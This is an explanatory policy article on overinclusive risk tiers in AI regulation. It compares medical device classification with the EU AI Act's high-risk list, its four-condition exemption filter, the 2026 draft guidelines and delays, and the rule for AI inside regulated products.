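# Overinclusive Risk Tiers in AI Regulation and the Cost of Misclassifying Benign Systems

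## How risk tiers work and the two ways they go wrong

A risk tier is a legal category of products or systems that all carry the same duties because the law presumes they pose similar risks. Governments have regulated medical devices by tier for decades, and lawmakers have since applied the method to artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some AI practices outright, puts heavy duties (documentation, human oversight, an assessment before sale) on a "high-risk" tier, and leaves most other systems nearly free of duties. Tiers are attractive because they focus effort on the most dangerous systems. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar proposal, which would impose extra rules on AI in medical devices or border control but none on parcel-sorting software.

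The United States has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk since 1976. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023) gives elastic bandages as an example of low-risk Class I, stethoscopes of moderate-risk Class II, and silicone breast implants of high-risk Class III. Makers of Class I devices need only meet general requirements, such as registering with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Class II devices must also meet special requirements, for instance on labelling, and usually need 510(k) clearance, which allows a device to be sold because it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), the strictest review, which usually requires clinical studies. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms in which the 510(k) route cost $24 million on average and delayed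 sales by ten months, while PMA cost $75 million. New kinds of device start in Class III "regardless of the risk they pose", according to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, though the agency can later move a whole device type to another class.

A tiered scheme can misclassify a system in two ways. Over-classification places it in a stricter tier than its risk warrants, and under-classification places it in a laxer one. These terms describe how a particular system is treated, while "overinclusive" and "underinclusive" describe the rule. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) calls a rule overinclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the law's objective, and underinclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Schuett's example is the term "AI" itself, since most definitions of it include game-playing programs that nobody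 needs to regulate. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Someone has to check a firm's work if the firm misreads a good rule, but checking compliance with a bad rule only enforces the rule's mistake.

### Why a general rule errs both ways

Regulators could judge each AI system on its own instead of sorting systems into tiers. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) examines this kind of choice through a US regulation that barred anyone over sixty from piloting a commercial airliner. Suppose the policy is that pilots should retire when the expected harm from accidents they might cause outweighs the cost of finding and training a replacement. A regulator could express that policy as an age limit (no flying after the sixtieth birthday), a standard (no flying for anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident") or a set of tables that combine factors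 such as age, flying hours, blood pressure and eyesight. The age limit is easy to understand, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may pass some who should stop. The standard sounds faithful to the policy, but different officials will apply it differently. The tables might sort pilots accurately, though they would be laborious to use.

Adding an exception does not solve this problem. If fit sixty-year-olds may keep flying, someone has to define "fit". Diver's possible definitions range from "reasonably healthy", which is vague, to being able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in forty minutes, which is clear but has little to do with flying a plane. The exemptions in AI laws have the same problem.

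*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) was an early economic study of the choice between precise rules and loose standards. Later research focuses largely on who has to work out what the law requires, and when. A precise rule takes more work to write, because someone has to settle its content beforehand. A loose standard takes more work to apply, because firms have to guess what it requires and officials and courts have to work it out afresh in each case. Rules therefore tend to work better where similar cases recur often. The FDA, for example, regulates more than 190,000 distinct devices, which it groups into some 1,700 types, and it is hard to imagine it assessing each device from scratch.

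So any rule that people can follow will misclassify some cases. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates this with an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some driving above 55 miles per hour is safe and some below it is dangerous. Similarly, a strict tier can be well drawn even if it includes a few harmless systems. That depends on how many there are, how burdensome their duties are, and which dangerous systems the rule also catches.

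Some rules cover far more or far less than they should, by a margin that convenience can't excuse. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first of its kind in the US, defined them so broadly that it also covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow. Congress wrote it to collect royalties on digital copying but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives, so a court held that it did not cover an early MP3 player, and the act was obsolete within six years.

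A sound rule can also become outdated. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines above 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and by the end of 2000 officials had raised the threshold to 85 billion.

### Four ways to draw the line

AI and device laws set the boundaries of risk tiers in four main ways. One is to list uses, as the EU AI Act does for much of its high-risk tier, which covers education, employment, the courts and other sensitive fields. A list is easy to read, but it includes trivial tools in a listed field along with dangerous ones, and it omits harmful uses nobody foresaw until someone adds them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports legal scholar Ebers's complaint that the Act's categories are predefined and inflexible.

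The US federal government defines high-impact AI with a legal test in words, which is more flexible than a numerical one. Such a test, like Diver's "unreasonable risk", can follow the lawmaker's purpose closely, but two careful readers can still reach different answers. Detailed, rule-based criteria narrow the disagreement. The EU's medical device regulation uses them to sort products, according to *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who classify their own AI systems.

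Lawmakers can also reuse existing legal categories. The AI Act treats some AI as high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates. This avoids a new judgement about risk, but the existing category is based on the danger of the product, and the AI inside may contribute little to that danger.

The law can also use a number, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sets a sharp boundary. Two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of it.

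### Who classifies, and what they gain

Under the AI Act, most of the compliance work falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and markets it under their own name. Providers benefit from a low tier, and so do deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use the system professionally. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which a firm chooses the measurement method that gives the result it wants. For instance, a provider could estimate the probability of harm only from recorded incidents and then collect very little data. If no incidents are recorded, the estimated probability and the estimated risk are both zero.

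Developers can also get a lighter tier in other ways. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a developer might "benchmark shop" by running only the tests where its model does not look especially capable. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) points out that a firm can also split a system into modules or rebrand it without making it any safer.

For medical devices, the regulator does more of the sorting. The FDA assigns each device type to a class by regulation, and a maker looks up its product's class or formally asks the agency. But Gasiola and colleagues suggest that regulators may favour a high classification because it lets them scrutinise a system more closely.

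Makers do not always want the lowest class. Rogers points out that US device makers face product-liability costs of up to 3.8% of revenue, and that in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law. Class I devices lack this protection. An expensive approval process also favours firms that already know it, so a company with an approved product may be content to see its competitors face the same review.

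### When duties are worth their cost

Whoever does the classifying, one can ask whether a system belongs in the strict tier at all. Duties pay for a system when

probability of harm × size of harm × share of the harm that the duties prevent > cost of the duties + benefits lost

The benefits lost are what people would have gained from products that the duties delay or keep off the market. The share of harm prevented is the easiest factor to forget, but a duty that would do nothing about the danger is not justified, even if the system is very dangerous.

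In an invented example, a high-risk category holds 1,000 AI systems, 50 of which would each cause 10 million euros of harm. The duties cost 250,000 euros per system and prevent half of that harm. For simplicity, they drive no useful product off the market. Applying the duties to all 1,000 systems costs 250 million euros and prevents 250 million euros of harm, so the law breaks even, although 950 of the systems are harmless and don't need the duties.

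An exemption could release 700 of the 1,000 systems from the duties, five of them harmful, and require each of the 700 to file paperwork costing 10,000 euros. Duties on the remaining 300 would cost 75 million euros and the paperwork 7 million, for a total of 82 million. The law would still prevent half the harm from the 45 harmful systems it covers, or 225 million euros, so the net gain would be 143 million.

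| Invented scenario | Cost (million €) | Harm prevented (million €) | Net (million €) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 systems covered | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 700 exempt, 5 of them harmful | 82 | 225 | +143 |
| 700 exempt, 33 of them harmful | 82 | 85 | +3 |
| 700 exempt, 34 of them harmful | 82 | 80 | −2 |

Each harmful system that is exempted forgoes 5 million euros of prevention, so the exemption does worse than full coverage once about 34 get through. A random draw of 700 systems would include 35 harmful ones on average, so the exemption only has to screen slightly better than chance. The threshold is this high only because full coverage had no net benefit. If each harmful system did 20 million euros of harm instead of 10 million, full coverage would yield a net 250 million, and the exemption would do worse once 17 harmful systems got through. But firms choose whether to claim the exemption,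 and any firm saves 240,000 euros by doing so, whether or not its system is harmful, so the result depends heavily on whether anyone checks the claims.

In practice, the probability and size of a harm are hard to estimate. Probability is ambiguous because, as Gasiola and colleagues observe, the chance that one interaction with a system causes harm may be tiny while the chance that some interaction does so within a year is high. Size is even harder to estimate, because many of the harms at issue are to rights such as privacy or free expression. When it prepared the Act, the European Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues propose ranking such harms by severity instead.

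They also read the Act as balancing roughly the quantities in the formula above, but considering severity first. Multiplying probability by size can make an extreme but very unlikely harm look minor, and the Act does not follow the formula in such cases. It prohibits the police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, however low the probability of harm in a given case. The formula is probably a better guide to the high-risk tier, where the question is whether particular duties are worth imposing, than to outright bans.

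### Why one error is easier to see

People injured by a dangerous product that a regulator under-classified can be identified, and there are medical reports and perhaps lawsuits. But if over-classification makes a product too expensive to develop, nobody can identify the patients it would have helped. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to lean towards the stricter tier.

The economist Sam Peltzman made this point in a 1973 study of drug regulation. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. A 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that approvals of innovative new drugs fell from an average of 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year from 1965 onwards. Peltzman argued that consumers lost substantially more from this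 slowdown than they gained. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call it a second thalidomide tragedy, larger than the first and almost unknown. But the drop in approvals alone can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show how many of the missing drugs would have worked.

The main reply is that buyers value the confidence that review gives them. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, model a regulator that can veto a product and a firm that must run experiments to win approval. The experiments leave buyers less uncertain about approved products, so more people use them, even if average safety barely improves. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a direct answer to Peltzman, adds that without a regulator to judge them, cheap, poor trials would drive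 out good ones. The Carpenter model is deliberately simple and leaves out many of the costs of review.

Evidence for both sides comes from coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the EU, which at the time required only proof of safety, with the US, which also required proof of effectiveness. From 2004 to 2013, European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, while American doctors had 11. The loss of products is usually unseen, but it can be counted here because stents missing from one market were on sale in the other.

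But European hospitals used a stent more, and more steadily, while it was going through American trials. Stents outside those trials showed no such pattern. Grennan and Town estimate that the American requirements were about right and that Europe would have gained 3–7% in total surplus from more testing. Their study covers one high-risk product under two regimes that shared a safety standard, so it is weak evidence about bandages or parcel sorters. It also doesn't account for stents that were never developed.

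The imbalance may be smaller with AI. A failed implant hurts, but Gasiola and colleagues note that privacy harms do not always leave visible evidence, and that tracing the wider effects of something like a résumé-scoring tool is difficult and costly. Someone unfairly rejected by such a tool may never learn that it was involved, so under-classification can go unreported too.

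## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses and its exemption

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which are mostly decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a visa. Article 6(3), an exemption known as the filter, lets a provider declare a listed system not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions.

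The list and the filter are short, so much depends on how regulators interpret them. The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day nevertheless expects them to become a benchmark for the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act.

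### A closed list in eight areas

Annex III names eight areas and, within each, the particular uses that count as high-risk.

| Area | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; sorting them by sensitive traits; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education and training | Deciding admissions; evaluating learning outcomes; assessing the right level of education; detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
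| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people; managing them at work |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; creditworthiness; pricing of life and health insurance; handling emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; risk of offending; profiling in investigations |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Polygraphs; risk assessment of people who want to enter or stay; examining visa, asylum and residence applications; identifying people |
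| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges and dispute resolution; influencing elections or referendums |

The list is closed, so software for a school or a police force is outside the tier unless it serves one of the listed uses. The Commission expects that most AI in the eight areas will stay outside. Its draft gives many examples of the boundaries. Software that rates people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that rates companies from their balance sheets is not. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo only verifies identity, which the list leaves out. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, it identifies people remotely, which the list includes. An accounting firm can use AI to detect money laundering without entering the law enforcement category, because the firm is meeting its own legal duty, not acting for the police.

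The accounting example shows how a list can be underinclusive. A false alarm from the firm's software could put an innocent client under suspicion, much as one from police software could, but the list's law enforcement uses cover only systems used by or for the authorities.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission reads the critical infrastructure area narrowly. A system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure to be covered, which excludes tools that only inform operators, optimise a network or defend it against cyberattack. The Commission reads the employment uses much more broadly.

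Being on the list does not make a system illegal, but its provider must manage its risks, govern its data, be open about how it works, provide for human oversight and enter it in an EU database. Some deployers must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

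### What the provider says the system is for

A system serves a listed use if that use is part of its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider has to determine this before putting the system on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Foreseeable misuse does not count because it lies outside the intended purpose. However, a customer who puts an ordinary tool to a listed use may take on the provider's duties instead. For example, a supermarket that bought software for sorting customer letters and began sorting job applications with it could become the provider of a high-risk system.

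This test is fairly easy to apply because it does not require estimating how likely or severe a harm would be. But the provider writes the documents that decide the outcome, and it benefits from a lower tier. The European Commission therefore wants any limits on use to appear clearly and consistently in all of the provider's materials. A clause in the terms of service that forbids hiring decisions has no effect if the advertisements show recruiters using the product.

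Paragraph 12 of the draft applies the same idea to general-purpose tools such as chatbots. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Large model providers object that this would put nearly every general-purpose model in the high-risk tier, because such models can do most of the listed tasks on request.

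abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, rejects the objection. The writer sits on the Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside expertise on the Act, and points out that paragraph 12 catches a system for how its provider presents it, and that capability alone is not enough. Providers can accept the duties, for the whole system or for its high-risk parts, or they can fence the high-risk uses off. They already train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they can hardly plead that they are unable to restrict them.

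That is a fair account of the paragraph, but the comparison with bombs is weaker. Comparing five CVs is ordinary reading, and a model trained to refuse it would probably refuse many other harmless requests. A clear exclusion in the contract, with consistent marketing, looks more practical, and paragraph 12 seems to allow it. The paragraph is still hard to square with the rule on misuse. A foreseeable use that the provider never mentions can count as intended if the product is general, but not if it is specialised.

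### The filter's four conditions

A system that passes the filter is not classified as high-risk, so neither its provider nor its deployers have the high-risk duties. The reason given in the Act's preamble is that a system that meets one of the conditions typically does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The filter applies only to Annex III, not to AI that is high-risk because of the product it is part of.

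The first condition covers a system that performs a narrow procedural task. The Act's examples are turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The Commission adds software that sorts school applications by the grade the child is applying for, without judging whether the child is suitable. Software that spots incomplete forms so staff can return them could also meet the condition. A system fails it once it makes a value judgement about the material, for instance by scoring or ranking it.

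The second is for systems that improve the result of a completed human activity, such as software that polishes a finished text. The AI may refine that result but not replace it. The Commission would allow tools that flag errors or contradictions in finished work, link each conclusion to its evidence, or convert a document into an accessible format. It would not allow a system that checks a plan and produces a substantially different one. Any improvement must also leave the legal and economic position of the people affected unchanged, which could be hard to reconcile with the permitted examples. If a tool flags a contradiction in a finished decision to refuse a benefit, and the official then grants the benefit, the claimant's position has changed. Presumably the tool still qualifies because the official made the change, but the Commission could make this clearer.

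Under the third condition, a system may look for patterns in past decisions, or for departures from them. The Act's example is software that detects oddities in how a teacher grades. This condition gives the AI a more substantial role than the others do, because its findings may lead a person to reopen a decision and change it. The Commission sets three limits:

- The human assessment must be complete before the AI looks at it.
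- The AI may only compare the decision with earlier ones. It may not work out criteria from the earlier decisions and propose a new assessment.
- A person must properly review any discrepancy, considering everything that went into the original assessment along with the AI's finding.

A system that reviews benefits officers' past eligibility checks for quality control could qualify for the exemption, as long as it does not propose outcomes in live cases or evaluate the staff.

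The fourth condition exempts a system that does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or linking files. The preparation has to come before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during one. The most important factor is how close the output comes to the final decision. A system that shows a benefits officer the relevant statutes, case law and internal guidance could be exempt, since this general background would be the same for many claimants, but one that recommends what to do about a particular claimant could not.

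### Exits that the Commission closes

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling, a term borrowed from EU data protection law, means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, finances, health or reliability. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling. Customs software that uses routes, container numbers and payment methods to estimate which shipments are likely to break the rules isn't profiling either, because it evaluates goods, not people.

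One of the Commission's examples shows how broadly the profiling exception applies. An employer uses AI to check whether its hiring decisions depart from past patterns, which could meet the third condition for exemption. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the exemption does not apply, even though the people profiled are recruiters rather than job applicants. Much of Annex III consists of evaluating individuals, whether as borrowers, suspects or employees, so the exemption is mainly useful for tools with a peripheral role in a listed use, such as software that handles the paperwork.

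A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk tier by requiring a person to approve the system's output. The Commission reasons that a human reviewer does not change what the system is for, and that the tier itself requires human oversight, so oversight cannot also be grounds for exemption. A further reason is that an official with hundreds of files to clear may simply accept whatever the software suggests. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the AI's own task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves finished work.

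The draft also deals with firms that split a system into harmless-looking modules, a tactic that *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns about. If several AI components together materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, and an exemption for one component no longer applies. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions towards a high-risk purpose. A genuinely separable procedural component can keep its exemption if it does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. This condition may be hard to apply to document software, whose purpose is to structure what an official will read.

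### A worked example: sorting visa files

The Commission's most useful example is software for an immigration office. It scans each visa file, converts the scans into text, sorts the documents into fixed folders such as "identity documents", "travel itinerary" and "translations", and marks exact duplicates.

Software that scans and files visa applications starts out as high-risk because examining those applications is a listed use. It could leave the tier under the exemption's first condition, since scanning and filing are narrow procedural tasks. It handles a lot of personal data but does not profile applicants, because it does not evaluate them. If it is not part of a larger system that influences the decision, the provider can document its assessment, register the software and sell it without the high-risk duties.

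If the provider adds a feature that labels each document "useful" or "less useful" to the officer, the software does not meet the first condition under the Commission's draft. The same is true if it ranks documents by merit, hides some of them, suggests next steps or assesses credibility. The other conditions are unlikely to help. The officer has not yet completed an assessment that the software could improve or compare with earlier ones, and a label on a particular applicant's letter evaluates the case rather than providing general background. The software stays in the high-risk tier even if officers must read every document.

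There is a good reason for drawing the line here, since an officer in a hurry may skip a "less useful" letter that contains the applicant's best evidence. But the line is less clear than the example suggests. The Act gives searching as an example of preparatory work, and most search tools list the most relevant results first. An officer who types "employment contract" into the permitted software may therefore get a ranked list of documents. This may still count as preparatory work because the officer chose the query, or because ranking by relevance is not a judgement of merit, but a provider would have to guess.

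### Harmless systems that meet no condition

Suppose the immigration office tests the labelling feature for a year. Officers read every document whatever its label, and an audit finds that the labels changed no decisions. The audit would not take the software out of the high-risk tier, because the European Commission takes the position in paragraph 88 of the draft that the four conditions are exhaustive, that regulators must interpret them narrowly, and that there is no separate assessment of whether a system is risky.

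The Commission also accepts that a system which meets a condition may be exempt "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". Scanning is a standard example of a narrow procedural task, but if the software misreads a date, an officer might refuse a visa because of it.

The wording of the Act gives some support to both sides. Article 6(3), as currently worded and reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), begins with the principle that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The word "including" suggests that a system can be harmless in other ways. The article then provides that this principle "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". A provider could therefore argue that meeting one condition is enough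 for an exemption but not necessary, and that a good audit should do just as well.

Article 6(6) is the best evidence for the Commission's reading. It lets the Commission add new conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of listed systems that pose no significant risk. New conditions would hardly be needed if a provider could already exempt such a system by proving it harmless. The provision also shows that lawmakers expected the four conditions to leave some harmless systems in the high-risk tier.

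A closed set of conditions makes the outcome more predictable and evasion harder. A provider can compare its system's task with four descriptions, and an authority can check the comparison from the documents. An open test of risk would invite the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn of. The audit in the visa example might be honest, but a regulator would have to examine every such audit closely to find out. The Commission also argues that the filter should be read narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

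The obvious drawback is over-classification, which forces providers of harmless tools to take on the full duties or remove features that people find useful. If the audit is right, the visa software is probably worse without the labels. The gain in certainty is also smaller than it seems, because words such as "narrow", "improve", "preparatory" and "proper" themselves need interpreting, as "fit" does in Diver's example of the airline pilots. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, made a related complaint in its response to the consultation. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the group asked for clearer interpretations of key provisions and warned that several of the examples could lead to inconsistent application.

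The incentives also push honest firms towards the strict tier. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption may have to make its system meet all the high-risk requirements, and it faces penalties if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. A provider that qualifies for the exemption but doesn't claim it only pays for unnecessary compliance, and no authority will point out the mistake. Reading the vague conditions narrowly makes this worse for cautious firms and does little to stop reckless ones, because regulators have to catch those firms in any case.

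The Commission's reading still seems better. A test of actual risk would be more accurate, but it would leave the hardest judgement to the party with the most to gain from it. The Commission should therefore add conditions when it finds harmless systems that meet none of the existing four.

### How the list and the filter can change

The Act lets the Commission amend both the filter and the list through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts itself.

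| Provision | Change | Requirement | Commission's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(6) | Add or modify a filter condition | Concrete and reliable evidence of listed systems without significant risk | May act |
| Article 6(7) | Delete a filter condition | Concrete and reliable evidence that deletion is necessary to maintain protection | Must act |
| Article 7(1) | Add or modify a listed use | The use is in one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the systems already listed | May act |
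| Article 7(3) | Remove a listed use | The use no longer poses any significant risk, and removal does not lower overall protection | May act |

These powers favor strictness. The Commission must delete a condition when evidence shows that protection requires it, but it may choose whether to add one when evidence shows that harmless systems are being classified as high-risk. Under Article 6(8), no change to the conditions may reduce the overall level of protection. That need not block a new condition, since exempting a harmless system does not reduce protection. But any condition will let a few harmful systems through, so a strict reading of Article 6(8) could rule out a change that exempts hundreds of harmless systems and one dangerous one.

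Removing a use from the list is even harder. Article 7(3) refers to a system that "no longer" poses significant risks, which fits a technology that has become safer better than one that was never dangerous. Removal also exempts every system with that use from the high-risk rules. In the invented example earlier, the Commission could hardly say that the category poses no significant risk, although most of its systems are harmless. A new filter condition could exempt the harmless ones.

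Adding a use to the list is easier than removing one, and an overinclusive list makes it even easier. Article 7(1) requires a new use to pose at least as much risk as uses already on the list. On a literal reading, a use with modest risk could qualify because its risk equals that of some mild use lawmakers included in 2024.

The Act's criteria for these comparisons include how far people depend on the outcome, whether they can opt out, how easily someone can reverse a mistake, and what harm the AI has already done. Another criterion is the size and likelihood of the system's benefits, which are part of what is lost through over-classification. The criteria omit the cost of complying with the Act's duties, so the Commission can consider a use's benefits without asking whether the benefits of regulating it justify that cost.

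The Commission can fairly easily correct under-classification within the Act's eight high-risk areas, but it cannot add a use outside them. If a dangerous use of AI emerged in another field, the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act.

All four powers require evidence, and a firm that drops a useful feature to stay out of the high-risk tier produces none. The Commission must review the list every year, which gives firms one opportunity to provide evidence. Its 2025 consultation on high-risk AI asked for input to that review, according to the questions published by AFME, a trade body for financial firms. abeldantas argues that model providers should use this kind of channel. For instance, a firm that thinks AI could grade students more fairly than people do should make that case under Article 7 rather than try to avoid classification.

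### The 2026 amendments

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was the delay in technical standards, which matter because the Act presumes that a provider who follows them complies with the corresponding duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on classification, which were due in February 2026 but appeared in draft three months later, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026).

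The delay postpones the duties by sixteen months for every listed system, harmless or dangerous, including those that lawmakers had most reason to worry about. Some systems will avoid the duties for longer, because the Act's transition rule covers a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030.

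The amending regulation did not change the filter's four conditions, and the dispute was over registration. As originally passed, the Act required a provider that used the filter to document its reasoning and enter the exempted system in the EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the database entry to save firms paperwork, but negotiators for Parliament and the governments restored it in their deal of May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). The consumer organisation BEUC thought the deal as a whole weakened key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity to simplify further.

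The provider of an exempted system must still document its assessment. The document must describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, state which exemption condition it meets and why, and show that it does no profiling. Authorities can request the document at any time and re-examine the classification. The Commission encourages businesses that are buying a system to look up its exemption in the database.

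Registration seems worth keeping. Nobody approves a claim to the exemption in advance, so without the database an authority would have to learn of a system by other means before it could ask to see the assessment. The entries could also help with over-classification, because they will show the kinds of tools that providers consider harmless and the conditions they rely on. They will not show harmless tools that meet no condition, and the Commission would need to know about those before it could use Article 6(6).

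The consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, a month later than first planned. The compliance firm Secure Privacy (2026) expected a final version by the end of the year, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December. Until it does, paragraphs 12 and 88 could change, and providers deciding whether to claim the exemption can consult only the draft.

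## The EU AI Act's rule for AI inside regulated products

EU law regulated the safety of lifts, toys and gas boilers long before any of them contained AI. Article 6(1) of the AI Act builds on those older laws. It makes an AI system high-risk if two conditions hold:

- The system is a safety component of a product that one of the laws in the Act's Annex I covers, or is itself such a product.
- The product needs a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent approved body before the product goes on sale.

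A safety component is a part that serves to prevent harm, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The filter does not apply here. The AI stays in the tier even if it is sold separately from the product, as an add-on or a software update.

Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, gas appliances, radio equipment and medical devices, and the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI in those products. Section B includes the laws on cars and aircraft. For AI in those products, the Act defines which systems are high-risk but leaves the duties to the product laws, which are supposed to include matching requirements eventually. AI that steers a car can therefore be high-risk even though the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to its provider.

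### A tier borrowed from other laws

The AI Act relies on product law's existing assessment of how dangerous a lift or a toy is, so any mistakes in that assessment carry over into the Act.

EU product laws draw on a common set of assessment procedures, labelled A to H. Under module A, manufacturers check their own design and production. Nearly all the others involve a notified body, which is an approved outside assessor. EU guidance advises lawmakers to choose procedures in proportion to a product's risk, but also to consider how complex its design is and whether it is made in large series or to order. A product may therefore need outside assessment partly because its design is complex, and any AI safety component inside it then becomes high-risk.

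The rule can also be too narrow. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats AI in machinery as high-risk only for the types of machine that the EU's Machinery Regulation singles out for stricter assessment. AI that steers any other machine is not classed as high-risk, even if a fault in it could injure a bystander.

Some laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer use module A only if it follows official technical standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Commission counts products under these laws as needing outside assessment whichever route the manufacturer takes, since a firm could otherwise choose its tier by choosing its assessment route. The reason is sensible, but it is odd to call an assessment "required" when a firm can lawfully skip it, and this reading puts more products in the tier.

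The rule also over-classifies some AI by accident. Suppose a firm sells a plug-in electric heater with AI that cuts the power when it detects overheating. Without Wi-Fi, the heater falls under a general law on electrical equipment that Annex I does not list, so its AI is not high-risk. With Wi-Fi, it falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which Annex I does list. Under that directive, the firm may check the heater's fire safety itself unconditionally, but it may check the radio itself only if it follows the official standards. On the Commission's reading, that condition means the heater needs outside assessment, so the fire-prevention AI becomes high-risk because of a Wi-Fi chip that has nothing to do with fire.

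A mistake of this kind is harder to correct than one in Annex III because the Commission cannot amend Annex I. Lawmakers have to change either the product law or the AI Act.

### Two ways to be a safety component

The AI Act borrows only partly from product laws, because it has its own definition of a safety component. The definitions in those laws do not count under the Act, so a manufacturer may have to classify the same part twice.

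An AI system can meet the Act's definition through its intended purpose, which the provider determines, as with the uses in Annex III. The Commission's examples include a vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area, and software that detects when a safety-related part is wearing out. A system that supervises another safety system also qualifies.

A system can also qualify because its failure would be dangerous, whatever purpose its provider states. AI that times the closing of lift doors may be meant only to move people efficiently, but it could injure someone if it malfunctioned. Failure includes wrong outputs, slow responses and a gradual decline in performance. The failure must pose a more than theoretical danger to health, safety or property. Inconvenience and purely financial loss do not count, but serious psychological trauma does. Providers have less influence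 over this test because the evidence comes from the system's design and engineers' analysis of how it can fail.

The draft guidelines illustrate the difference with two kinds of household heating software. One adjusts combustion in a gas appliance to save fuel. Saving fuel is not a safety purpose, but the software is a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The other learns when people are at home and schedules the heating accordingly. It is not a safety component if a fault would only leave the house chilly or raise the bill.

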